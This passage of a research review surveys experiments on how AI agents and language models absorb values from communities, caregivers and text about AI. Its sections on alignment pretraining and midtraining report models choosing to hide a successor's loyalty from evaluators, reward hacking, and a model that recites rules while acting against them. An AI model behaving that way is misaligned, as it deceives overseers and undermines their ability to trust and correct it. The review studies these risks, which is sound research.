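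The result depends heavily on the researchers' decision to treat an onion in another chef's hands as equivalent to money in another agent's account. They made this link by hand, as they did the original list of features. An agent that gets a reward of 0.27 instead of 0.08 for keeping the other one solvent unsurprisingly donates more. The task shows that an agent can plan sensibly with a transferred reward, but not that it can recognize a new situation as one that calls for generosity.

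The 0.27 and 0.08 are also doubtful measures of generosity. Each training record stopped when the player put the onion down, before the other chef could pick it up, so within a record the feature "other agent has onion" could only reflect earlier sharing or onions the other chef had fetched itself. A separate feature recorded whether an onion was on the counter, and the agent trained on Latino play valued that more highly as well. The algorithm had to divide the credit for sharing between these two features, and the donation task used only one of them.

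Nobody has tested whether Latino and White people would differ in the donation task as the agents did. Oliveira and colleagues recommend this test and say that a mismatch would mean the agents were culturally misaligned. They cite a study by the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If people's generosity depends on how they interpret a situation, generosity with onions may not carry over to money. The stakes in the kitchen were also low, since participants received about $2 however many soups they delivered.

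The experiment provides limited evidence for the upbringing argument, because the players were not a community in the sense used here. Each played alone with bots and could not approve or disapprove of the other players' choices. Sharing 0.24 onions per soup is an average tendency among people who gave the same answer on a form, and nobody enforced it as a norm. The agents didn't interact with the players either. The experiment didn't test whether the agents would keep what they had learned, because the researchers fixed each reward function before testing it.

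### Keeping the rewards of an absent caregiver

A learner that depends on praise has a problem when the person who praises it leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that a child learns to predict a caregiver's reactions and later uses these predictions as rewards. They built an agent that works this way, with a neural network they call an internal social reward model. The agent maximizes

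U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

Here R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the internal model's prediction of the caregiver's reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward when the caregiver is absent.

In the first task, the agent moves around a small grid with three obstacles and a green square, all in random positions. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. The environment gives no reward for reaching the green square, but the caregiver gives 0.4, slightly less than the penalty for nine steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to reach the square, but when the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, its performance fell rapidly to zero. It learned to stop going to the square because moving was still penalized and no longer brought any reward. The agent with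 the internal model kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

Brennan and colleagues' agent changes only when it encounters a contrary reward, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary agent keeps learning from the penalty for moving. An agent could also keep its habits if it stopped learning, but then it couldn't adapt to new surroundings.

To test adaptation, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and moved them to grids with five. Some agents then stopped learning, some kept learning from their internal rewards alone, and some kept learning from the caregiver's real rewards. Across ten runs, the agents with internal rewards did significantly better than those that had stopped learning, and not significantly worse than those that still had the caregiver. With only ten runs, a modest disadvantage could have gone undetected. Still,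 this is a better test of internalization than seeing whether a habit survives, because the agents with internal rewards had to work out new routes guided only by a prediction of the caregiver's approval.

In another set of grids, the caregiver's goal was for a second character to reach the green square, but a boulder blocked the way. The caregiver rewarded the agent whenever the character got there, and the agent learned to pick up the boulder and move it aside. After the caregiver left, agents with the internal model kept helping in new grids, while agents without it stopped.

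Internalization failed when the agent had too little experience of the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual data, then let the agent learn from that model alone. The agent's internal reward rose, but it reached the square less often. In one example it moved in loops because the model wrongly predicted that the caregiver would approve. They compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent increases its measured reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The value the agent kept after the caregiver left was not the caregiver's, but someone who checked only whether the agent was still pursuing a learned reward would have counted this as a success.

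Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the internal model's average squared error to about a tenth. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when one more piece of feedback would improve its internal rewards too little to be worth providing. They also point out that it matters what the caregiver rewards. If the caregiver praised their agent as soon as it had moved the boulder and finished its part, the agent would learn that moving boulders is the goal, whereas a human learner would probably realize that the praise was for helping.

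Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that the internal model resembles the reward model that developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. But their agent keeps the model and goes on learning from it, whereas developers normally use a reward model in training and leave it out of the finished assistant. Once the caregiver has gone, nothing corrects the internal model's mistakes or updates it if the caregiver's opinions change. An environment that offered much more than 0.4 for something else could also still draw the agent away from the caregiver's goal, because the formula adds environmental rewards to internal ones. The experiments didn't include such an alternative.

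They also had only one caregiver, a program that consistently rewarded one outcome. A community would give the agent many caregivers who disagree. An internal model trained on all of them would tend to predict their average reaction, which may not be how anyone in the community reacts.

### Learning the value systems of a society

A group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid has developed methods for learning from people who disagree. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that members of a society largely agree on what each value means but give the values different weights. The algorithm therefore learns one meaning for each value, then sorts the members into groups and learns a set of weights for each group. An agent could use these weights to treat members of different groups differently, which it couldn't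 do with one set of weights averaged over everyone.

The three criteria for judging the result all use disagreement, the proportion of pairs of options that two rankings put in a different order. The examples in the table use a hypothetical forum of ten members who compare pairs of replies by how candid and how encouraging they are, and by which one they prefer overall.

| Criterion | What it measures | Example from the forum |
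|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well the learned meaning of each value agrees with members' own judgements about that value | The algorithm agrees with members about which reply is more candid or more encouraging in 90% of pairs: 0.90 |
| Representativeness | How well each group's weights predict the overall preferences of its members | Six members have a group that predicts 80% of their preferences, and four have one that predicts 90%: 0.84 |
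| Conciseness | The disagreement between the two most similar groups | The two groups' weights lead to different preferences in 30% of pairs: 0.30 |

Coherence comes first. Among solutions with the best possible coherence, the algorithm looks for a high value of

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

which is about 1.9 in the forum example. Without conciseness, the algorithm could represent everyone perfectly by putting each member in a group of their own, which would say nothing about the society as a whole. To find the groups, it assigns each person to the group that best predicts their preferences, adjusts the weights to fit the new members, and repeats. It occasionally changes a solution at random so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor one.

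Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on the stated choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller had made nine choices, each between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains, and the researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The learned weights correctly predicted 80.7% of choices with everyone in one group and 84.5% with three groups.

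| Group | Average size | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups make some sense given why people were travelling, which the algorithm wasn't told. In the time group, 23% were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers, and the cost group had twice the usual proportion of shoppers. Grouping improved predictions only modestly, by about one more correct choice for every three travellers. The differences in trip purpose also suggest that the algorithm may have found different situations rather than people with different values, since someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest ticket on Saturday.

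We learn less from the study about what the travellers meant by these values. Coherence reached a perfect 1.0, but no traveller had said which route was more comfortable. The researchers made those judgements themselves, counting a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. When the two features conflicted, in 28% of cases, they left the judgement to the algorithm. With only one group to work with, the algorithm put nearly all the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this was a result of the leeway they had given it. "Comfort" may therefore include other things that influenced people's choices.

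A simpler model, trained to predict choices without regard to the three values, got about 96% right even though it treated all the travellers as one person. Its scores agreed with the definitions of time, cost and comfort only about half the time. So requiring an agent to explain people's choices in terms of a few named values reduces accuracy, here by about 12 percentage points. The loss may be worthwhile, since people can inspect and dispute a weight on cost more easily than an unexplained prediction. But the gap also means that the three values don't fully describe how these people chose trains, let alone how a society thinks about morality.

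### Asking members while the agent learns

The travellers made single choices, but most conduct involves a sequence of actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such sequences. As the agent learns how to act, members of the society compare pairs of its recent action sequences and choose which they prefer, both overall and according to each value. The researchers tested this on two simulated societies whose values they already knew. In one, 15 firefighters differed in how much weight they gave to professional practice and to saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 members differed in how much they wanted a car to reach its destination, protect pedestrians and avoid bumpy roads.

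In the firefighter society, the new method predicted 96.8% of members' preferences in comparisons it hadn't been trained on. The earlier method, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, predicted 91.5%. The difference in the agents' behaviour was much larger. In the worst case, the earlier method's policies fell short of the best possible score by about 47 points, and the new method's by less than 0.2. As with Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's undertrained agents, a reward function that was mostly right still produced useless behaviour. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest reward, and it may find one where the reward function is badly wrong. Asking people about what the agent is currently doing helps to correct such errors. This is an argument for keeping an agent in contact with a community, even when there is a large and accurate record of the community's past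 judgements.

The results also show that an algorithm looking for a concise description of a society can obscure some members' priorities. The researchers had given the car society 14 different sets of weights, with two members holding each. The algorithm found between four and six groups and still predicted 90.8% of preferences. Most members therefore shared a group with others whose priorities differed from theirs. This simplification is reasonable if the differences are slight, but average accuracy across all members can stay high even if the grouping fits a small minority badly.

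Grouping people by their choices, rather than by ethnicity as in the Overcooked experiment, still has the advantage that an agent could learn from how a person behaves instead of assuming that they resemble the average member of a category. Ethnicity explained so little of the variation in sharing in that experiment that an algorithm that sorted players into more and less generous groups would probably have put Latino and White people in both. To group people by their choices, though, the agent would first need some evidence about each newcomer.

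The methods limit which societies' values they can represent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out agents who want to see a value demoted, since no weight can be negative. This keeps an agent from learning to value cruelty as the opposite of kindness, but the algorithm also can't accurately describe a community that does. Because the methods add up weighted values, enough of one value can always make up for a loss in another, as in the linear policy that Brennan and colleagues studied. They therefore can't represent a person who would never endanger a pedestrian, however late the car was.

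The assumption of shared meanings may be the hardest to justify. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think it is reasonable in fields such as medicine, where people broadly agree on what autonomy or beneficence requires, but accept that it may fail in multicultural societies. Fairness, for example, can mean an equal division of work or a balance of give and take. In the office where women usually take the minutes, one colleague might call the arrangement unfair because the work is unequal, while another calls it fair because the men do favours in return. An algorithm built on the assumption that they mean the same thing could wrongly infer that the second colleague cares less about fairness, when the two disagree about what fairness is.

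## Training language models on what communities write

Many communities leave a large written record, though their members rarely compare pairs of options for researchers. A developer can train a language model on that record as in pretraining, without asking the members anything. The model might pick up the community's vocabulary, the opinions its members state, or the way they act. Evidence that it has picked up one of these is not evidence that it has picked up the others.

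### One party's tweets

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) took GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, and fine-tuned one copy on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower collection of text, which here was about 4.7 million tweets for each party, all from before 10 April 2020. The researchers classified users as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, and as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones.

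The two models completed sentences differently. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.4%. The Republican model's most likely word was "liar", at 3.0%, although "hero" came third at 2.1%.

To measure opinions, Jiang and colleagues took 30 people and groups from a national survey conducted in April 2020, such as Joe Biden, labor unions and big business. Each model wrote 1,000 continuations of a phrase like "Joe Biden is the", and a separate program classified each one as positive, neutral or negative. For about 29 of the 30 items (97.3%, averaged over five runs), the model with the warmer average belonged to the party whose members had given the warmer ratings in the survey.

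This result is less impressive than it sounds. Democrats gave the warmer rating to 21 of the 30 items, so a program that always answered "Democrats" would score 70%. A simple method that searched the tweets for each person's surname or group's name and averaged the sentiment of the matches scored 93.3%, about one item fewer than the fine-tuned models. GPT-3, a larger model without this training, also scored 93.3% when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The fine-tuned models also did much worse with some prompts, scoring 84.7% when given only the name.

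About 65% of the Republican model's generated tweets and 70% of the Democratic model's also appeared in the training data, so the models were often repeating what members had written. The models can still help researchers find out what a community says, but their tweets are weak evidence that they had absorbed a general outlook that would extend to new subjects. The researchers also measured only stated opinion. To study conduct, they would have had to give the models a task, such as helping a member of the other party draft a complaint, and check whether the help got worse.

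The users in each "community" may never have spoken to one another, and they were not typical of their parties. Both models rated the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) nevertheless proposes using the method to measure how partisan worldviews vary from place to place.

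### Text about how AI behaves

Text about AI, unlike most text, describes the kind of thing a language model is. Because developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant, a news story about a chatbot that deceived its users might affect its self-model in a way that a tweet about Dr. Fauci would not. The Pangolin experiment showed that a model can act on a description of a named assistant without seeing any examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in general have a similar effect.

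The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained them on another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, in a stage called midtraining. One model received ordinary text, mostly from the web. For a second, the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the collection, with other documents. Two more models received the ordinary text plus about 1% of documents written by language models. For one of these models, the added documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while for the other they showed AIs behaving well and explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

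The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. Tice and colleagues call the second kind of choice misaligned. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and generated the extra documents from these questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

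They also trained versions that received the extra documents only in the final billion tokens, half of which were about AI. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "After post-training" refers to the article questions, asked without telling the model in the prompt that it is an AI.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
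|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Good examples added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Adding good examples throughout training cut the misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. This was a much larger effect than removing text about AI had, possibly because a model trained without text about such situations doesn't learn what is at stake in them. But the removal experiment is more relevant to the influence of human communities, because the removed documents were largely what people had published about AI, while the added ones were written by language models.

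The filter was crude. It removed any document that named an AI company or used a general AI term, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". For example, it removed a report of a public hearing on the ethics of military AI. The lower score therefore can't be attributed to the removal of frightening stories alone.

The ordinary model, used as the baseline, may have had little disposition either way. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is close to that, and it favoured one option position more than any other model did. The scores of 9% and 73.5% are too far from 50% to be explained this way.

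All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The differences shrank but did not disappear. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the scores stayed roughly the same. The influence lasted better after its source was gone than it did in any of the small networks without replay in Brennan and colleagues' experiments, though the later training in those experiments, unlike the Python code, directly rewarded the opposite conduct.

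After post-training, the model that had read bad examples throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The models given good examples got somewhat worse, which the researchers attribute to safety data that dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests and not with AIs seeking power. So a developer can't predict how a finished assistant will behave just from whether the text about AI was flattering.

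Other methods could also achieve the benefit of good examples. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size from another developer, and it chose the misaligned action 17% of the time, or 8% when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

### Learning about AI or learning the test

The fall from 45% to 9% may have happened simply because the models learned which answer goes with each kind of question. For each article question, they were trained on an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and made the approved choice.

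The results on the textbook questions are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the score fell from 40% to 6% without any matching documents. But the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions, and in both sets the misaligned option would give the AI more resources or influence, or help it survive. A model could learn that the AI picks the more modest option in questions of this form.

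Fiction helped much less than the documents modelled on the test. In one experiment the researchers added 5,219 stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories should have helped considerably if the models were learning that AIs are good characters. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason for the difference. They also point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to generalise from a kind AI companion in a story to a decision about its successor.

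Answers to personality questions also suggest a fairly narrow change. Before post-training, good examples lowered the models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely affected broad traits such as extraversion. Post-training then removed most of the differences. Good examples also did not prevent the broader malice that training on insecure code can cause.

A model's knowledge of how an AI is expected to answer is part of its self-model only if the model applies that knowledge to itself. Researchers can test this by changing what the model is told it is. In one attempt, researchers trained a model on stories they had written about a virtuous entity with an invented name, then told the model that it was that entity. It chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. However, the researchers had also removed text about AI from its training data, which by itself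 reduces how often a model chooses the misaligned action.

A comparison within the post-training results is more informative. Adding "You are an AI assistant" to the prompt raised the ordinary model's rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. For the model trained on almost no text about AI, the same sentence changed the rate by about one point. This would be expected if the ordinary model had learned from the web that AIs behave badly and applied this to itself when told it was one. The evidence is thin because there was only one model of each kind. However, familiarity with the test can't explain the difference, because neither model was trained on the matching documents.

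A model's choice between A and B is also only indirect evidence of how it would act. The models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, so the researchers could measure what a model said an AI would do, but not what the model itself would do. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues that comes closer to measuring behavior. They found that training on documents stating that language models often exploit flaws in their reward made models do so more, and training on documents stating the opposite made them do so less.

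### Stated values and conduct after further training

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined how well this kind of learning holds up when later training is imperfect. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. A clerk can hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter that gives priority to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Because the world is fictional, the models could not have learned its rules in pretraining.

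The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They trained another copy on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They then trained both on the same 8,192 examples of decisions in which the crew that the charter called for was also the cheapest. When the charter later called for a more expensive crew, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. What the copies had read about clerks like themselves changed what they learned from the same examples. This is good evidence that text about an agent's motives can affect its decisions, at least when nothing contradicts it.

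The researchers then replaced just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. After this change, the copy that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. The same change in the opposite direction cut the other copy's profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. Charter-following also began to fall sharply as the crew the charter favoured got more expensive.

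In conversation, however, the copy that had seen the 164 examples hardly differed from the copy that hadn't. Its answers showed knowledge of the charter's clauses, endorsed them, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as the other copy's did. It described itself in line with the documents but made decisions like those in the examples. A model trained on a forum's code of conduct and a small number of upvoted insults might likewise recite the code but still insult people.

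This matters for any test of whether a community has changed an agent's self-model. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* reported that models can sometimes describe habits they learned only from examples. If the clerk could do this reliably, it should have said that it now preferred the cheapest crew, but it used the description of itself from the documents instead. Researchers testing whether a model can report on its own conduct should therefore look at cases where the training text describes the model one way and the examples train it to act another way, because a correct answer then can't come from the text. Baines and colleagues mention a second case of this kind, in which Qi and colleagues trained a model to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward but was indistinguishable from a normal model in conversation.

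Text also taught rules less well than examples did. In one experiment, the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Every model learned those five, including one that had never read the charter. A copy of GLM-4.5-Air that had read the charter followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that hadn't. The advantage shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a separate test with an invented version of Python, later examples of some rules made the models less likely to follow the rules they had only read about.

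The method of later training also mattered. In another model, Gemma-4-26B, documents about the charter raised compliance by 34 percentage points when the researchers then trained the model on example answers, but by 8 points when they instead used reinforcement learning without letting it reason first. Versions that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheapest crew.

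Developers' own results are mixed. Baines and colleagues report that a group at OpenAI found in March 2026 that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason. They also report that a group at Anthropic found in May that documents about Claude's constitution improved conduct in new tasks, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may have better methods. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their own experiments only once, and choosing crews is a simple task. Still, real feedback from a community is bound to include some votes that contradict its stated principles, and 2% is not a high proportion.

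Another approach is to train a model on documents that describe when its conduct should change. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on accounts of AIs that are permitted to misbehave in one marked context and behave normally outside it. The aim is for the model to associate any bad habits it learns later with that context. Baines and colleagues report that this can influence which habits spread, but the result depends on training details and cues in the prompt.

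### Training on the record of a simulated society

All these models were trained on finished text. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to give a model some of the social process that produces such text. They argue that people learn norms by acting, getting reactions and adjusting, while developers train language models in isolation.

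The researchers built societies of 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid, each agent running on a commercial language model from OpenAI. An agent received a sensitive question, for instance about something dangerous, and drafted an answer. Its neighbours rated the draft and explained their ratings, and the agent then revised the draft. Each agent could look up its earlier answers, which kept its opinions fairly consistent. Separate observers without memories scored how well the answers fitted social values and how engaging they were. The researchers also set a rule that gave the agents an incentive to improve. The simulation stopped when the product of the two scores no longer rose.

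The researchers turned the record into 169,000 training samples for a different model, Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. In the first stage, Alpaca learned to produce highly rated answers and avoid poorly rated ones. In the second, it learned to write the neighbours' criticisms. In the third, it received a bad answer and learned to criticize and correct it. The first and third stages minimized

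J_best + λ · Σ max(J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) · M, 0)

J is low when an answer is likely under the model, r is an answer's rating, and the sum runs over the lower-rated answers to the same question. M and λ are constants. The penalty for a lower-rated answer disappears once that answer is sufficiently less likely under the model than the best one, and the required gap grows with the difference in ratings. If the best answer scored 7, the gap for an answer that scored 3 is four times the gap for one that scored 6. So the model learns which answer the neighbours liked most and how much worse they thought the others were.

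Human judges rated the trained model's answers at 7.35 out of 10 on average, up from 5.49 for Alpaca. In a harder test, the researchers attached a bad answer to each question to mislead the model. Alpaca scored 2.52, a version trained only on the society's good answers scored 3.49, and the fully trained model scored 8.23, close to ChatGPT's 8.43. A version trained without the third stage scored 6.59.

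The last comparison is less surprising given that, in its third stage, the model was trained on questions accompanied by bad answers, which is almost exactly what the harder test contains. The model's improvement on subjects that the society hadn't discussed is more convincing. Its accuracy in choosing moral over immoral actions in short stories rose from 40% to 78%.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the society. Liu and colleagues report that the model learned faster and better from interacting agents than from agents without memories, which suggests that the interaction helped. But the agents already carried norms from OpenAI's training, and the researchers chose the rule that rewarded improvement. The neighbours' approval therefore passed existing norms on to a smaller model and did not need to create new ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulation may mostly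 reflect mainstream judgements, and suggest that representing other groups may require agents trained on those groups' writing, as in *CommunityLM*. They also treat norms as fixed and did not check whether the improvement survived further training.

The 2026 studies of documents about AI also rely on text written by language models, but those documents don't record agents criticizing and rating one another. A developer who wants a well-behaved model can now describe the desired conduct directly, which is simpler than simulating a society to produce it. The simulation would be worth the extra trouble if it could produce norms the developer hadn't thought of.

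### The missing exchange

These experiments are well suited to showing that text caused a change. Tice and colleagues' models had the same design and post-training and differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on, and the copies of GLM-4.5-Air differed only in their training documents and examples. The main weakness is that most conditions had a single run, because training a model is expensive, so nobody knows how much two runs on the same text would differ.

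None of the trained models took part in the communities they learned from. Alpaca learned from the record of a simulated society, but Liu and colleagues deliberately kept its underlying model out of the simulation because models can deteriorate when they train on their own output. No neighbour ever reacted to anything Alpaca wrote. When Jean Briggs missed a warning, her hosts repeated it more plainly, which a written record can't do for its reader. Newcomers also can't learn from the record how members would treat them, only how members treated one another.

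In one slow form of exchange, people write about the assistants they use, and their complaints about a forum's rude bot may end up in a later model's training text. Tice and colleagues' results make it plausible that this would affect the later model's behavior, but they don't settle whether it would improve or worsen it, since their model trained with bad examples throughout behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one.

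A researcher could measure the effect of taking part in a forum using a method from research on animal learning. One copy of a model would post in the forum and train on the replies to its posts. A second copy would train on the same posts and replies without posting, so only the first copy's mistakes would determine what members wrote next. If the first copy then followed the forum's norms better than the second, or described its own conduct more accurately, the difference would be due to taking part.

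## Simulated societies of language-model agents

In a simulated society, a program runs many copies of a language model and passes messages between them, so what one agent does affects what the others do next. A written record lacks this exchange. However, the model's weights usually stay fixed, so an agent changes only because the text in its context changes.

### The naming game

The naming game is a standard way to study how a convention can form without a leader. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't.

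In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 agents. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters and described a game between two players. It never mentioned a group, so agents had no incentive to seek agreement beyond the current pair.

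A game with four agents and two names, Q and M, might go like this:

| Round | One pair | Other pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1: Q, Agent 2: M (mismatch) | Agent 3: M, Agent 4: M (match) |
| 2 | Agent 1: M, Agent 3: M (match) | Agent 2: Q, Agent 4: M (mismatch) |
| 3 | Agent 2: M, Agent 3: M (match) | Agent 1: M, Agent 4: Q (mismatch) |
| 4 | Agent 1: M, Agent 2: M (match) | Agent 3: M, Agent 4: M (match) |

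Agents usually keep a name that has just worked and switch to their partner's name after a mismatch. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B, an agent that had played Q and whose partner had played M chose M next time in 95% of cases. If agents always followed this rule, a mismatched pair would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would never change. The group reaches agreement because agents sometimes depart from the rule, as Agent 1 does in round 4 when it keeps M after a mismatch. Once all agents remember only successes with M, the game gives them no reason to try Q.

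With ten names to choose from, groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed on one name by the fifteenth round. Groups running on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds as the smaller groups.

### A preference that single agents don't show

The names are equally good, so each should win about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues first asked single agents with empty memories to choose between Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. But when these agents played the game in groups, all 40 groups settled on M. All 40 Llama 3 groups did too, although single Llama 3 agents had chosen M slightly less than half the time. M won in 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups and 26 of 40 Claude groups. The evidence of a bias is weaker for Claude, since a fair coin would give a split at least that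 uneven about 8% of the time.

This collective bias comes from how the models respond to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent with the opposite history chose Q in only 45%. If the model treated the names alike, the two figures would be the same. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M 56% of the time, and each success with M made further successes more likely. So the model already had the preference, but a test with an empty memory couldn't detect it. The effect doesn't require post-training, because a version of Llama 3.1 without it also developed a preference between two random strings that it had at first chosen about equally.

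In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with a table of how likely it was to choose each name in each memory state. With two names and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 such states. Agents that used the table behaved much like agents that ran on the model itself, and they needed so little computation that it was practical to simulate very large groups.

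The experiments covered four models and 11 pairs of words, with 1,000 games of 24 agents each for every combination. Playing in a group could strengthen or reverse a preference that agents had when alone, or create one they had lacked. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but groups running on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", while groups running on the other two models settled on "her". Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

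Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a lucky run of early matches can decide the result, but in a large one such accidents average out. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, though a few large Llama groups never agreed. That size was two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another. Anyone with the table can therefore calculate which word a large group will adopt. The agents have to interact to reach a convention, but it reflects the model they all share more than the group's own history.

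The table also shows that an agent keeps little from its group. It remembers only its last five encounters, so after five encounters in a new group it will have kept nothing from the old one. It will then behave exactly like any other agent that has had the same five encounters.

### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group would abandon a convention. They started with groups that had already agreed on a name, then introduced agents that always used the other name. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the group.

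| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the favoured name | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The 16 Llama 2 agents were a majority.

Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Centola and colleagues in which the tipping point for human groups was about 25%. Only Claude's tipping point is close to this for both names. For the other models, it depends so much on which name the minority promotes that no single percentage describes them. The figures are also rough. Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory in this test, and the researchers ran it only three times. For models other than Llama 3, they counted a minority as successful only if it converted the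 group within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

### Whether the agents already know the game

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the agents may be reproducing their training data. Social scientists have written a lot about coordination games, and language models were probably trained on that work. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked what the rules resembled. Most recognized a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer predicted how the whole game would end. Prior knowledge can also affect human players, they point out, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook result in such games. They also object that the simulation program reduces an agent's list of names to the one that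 has just worked, which makes later matches on that name more likely.

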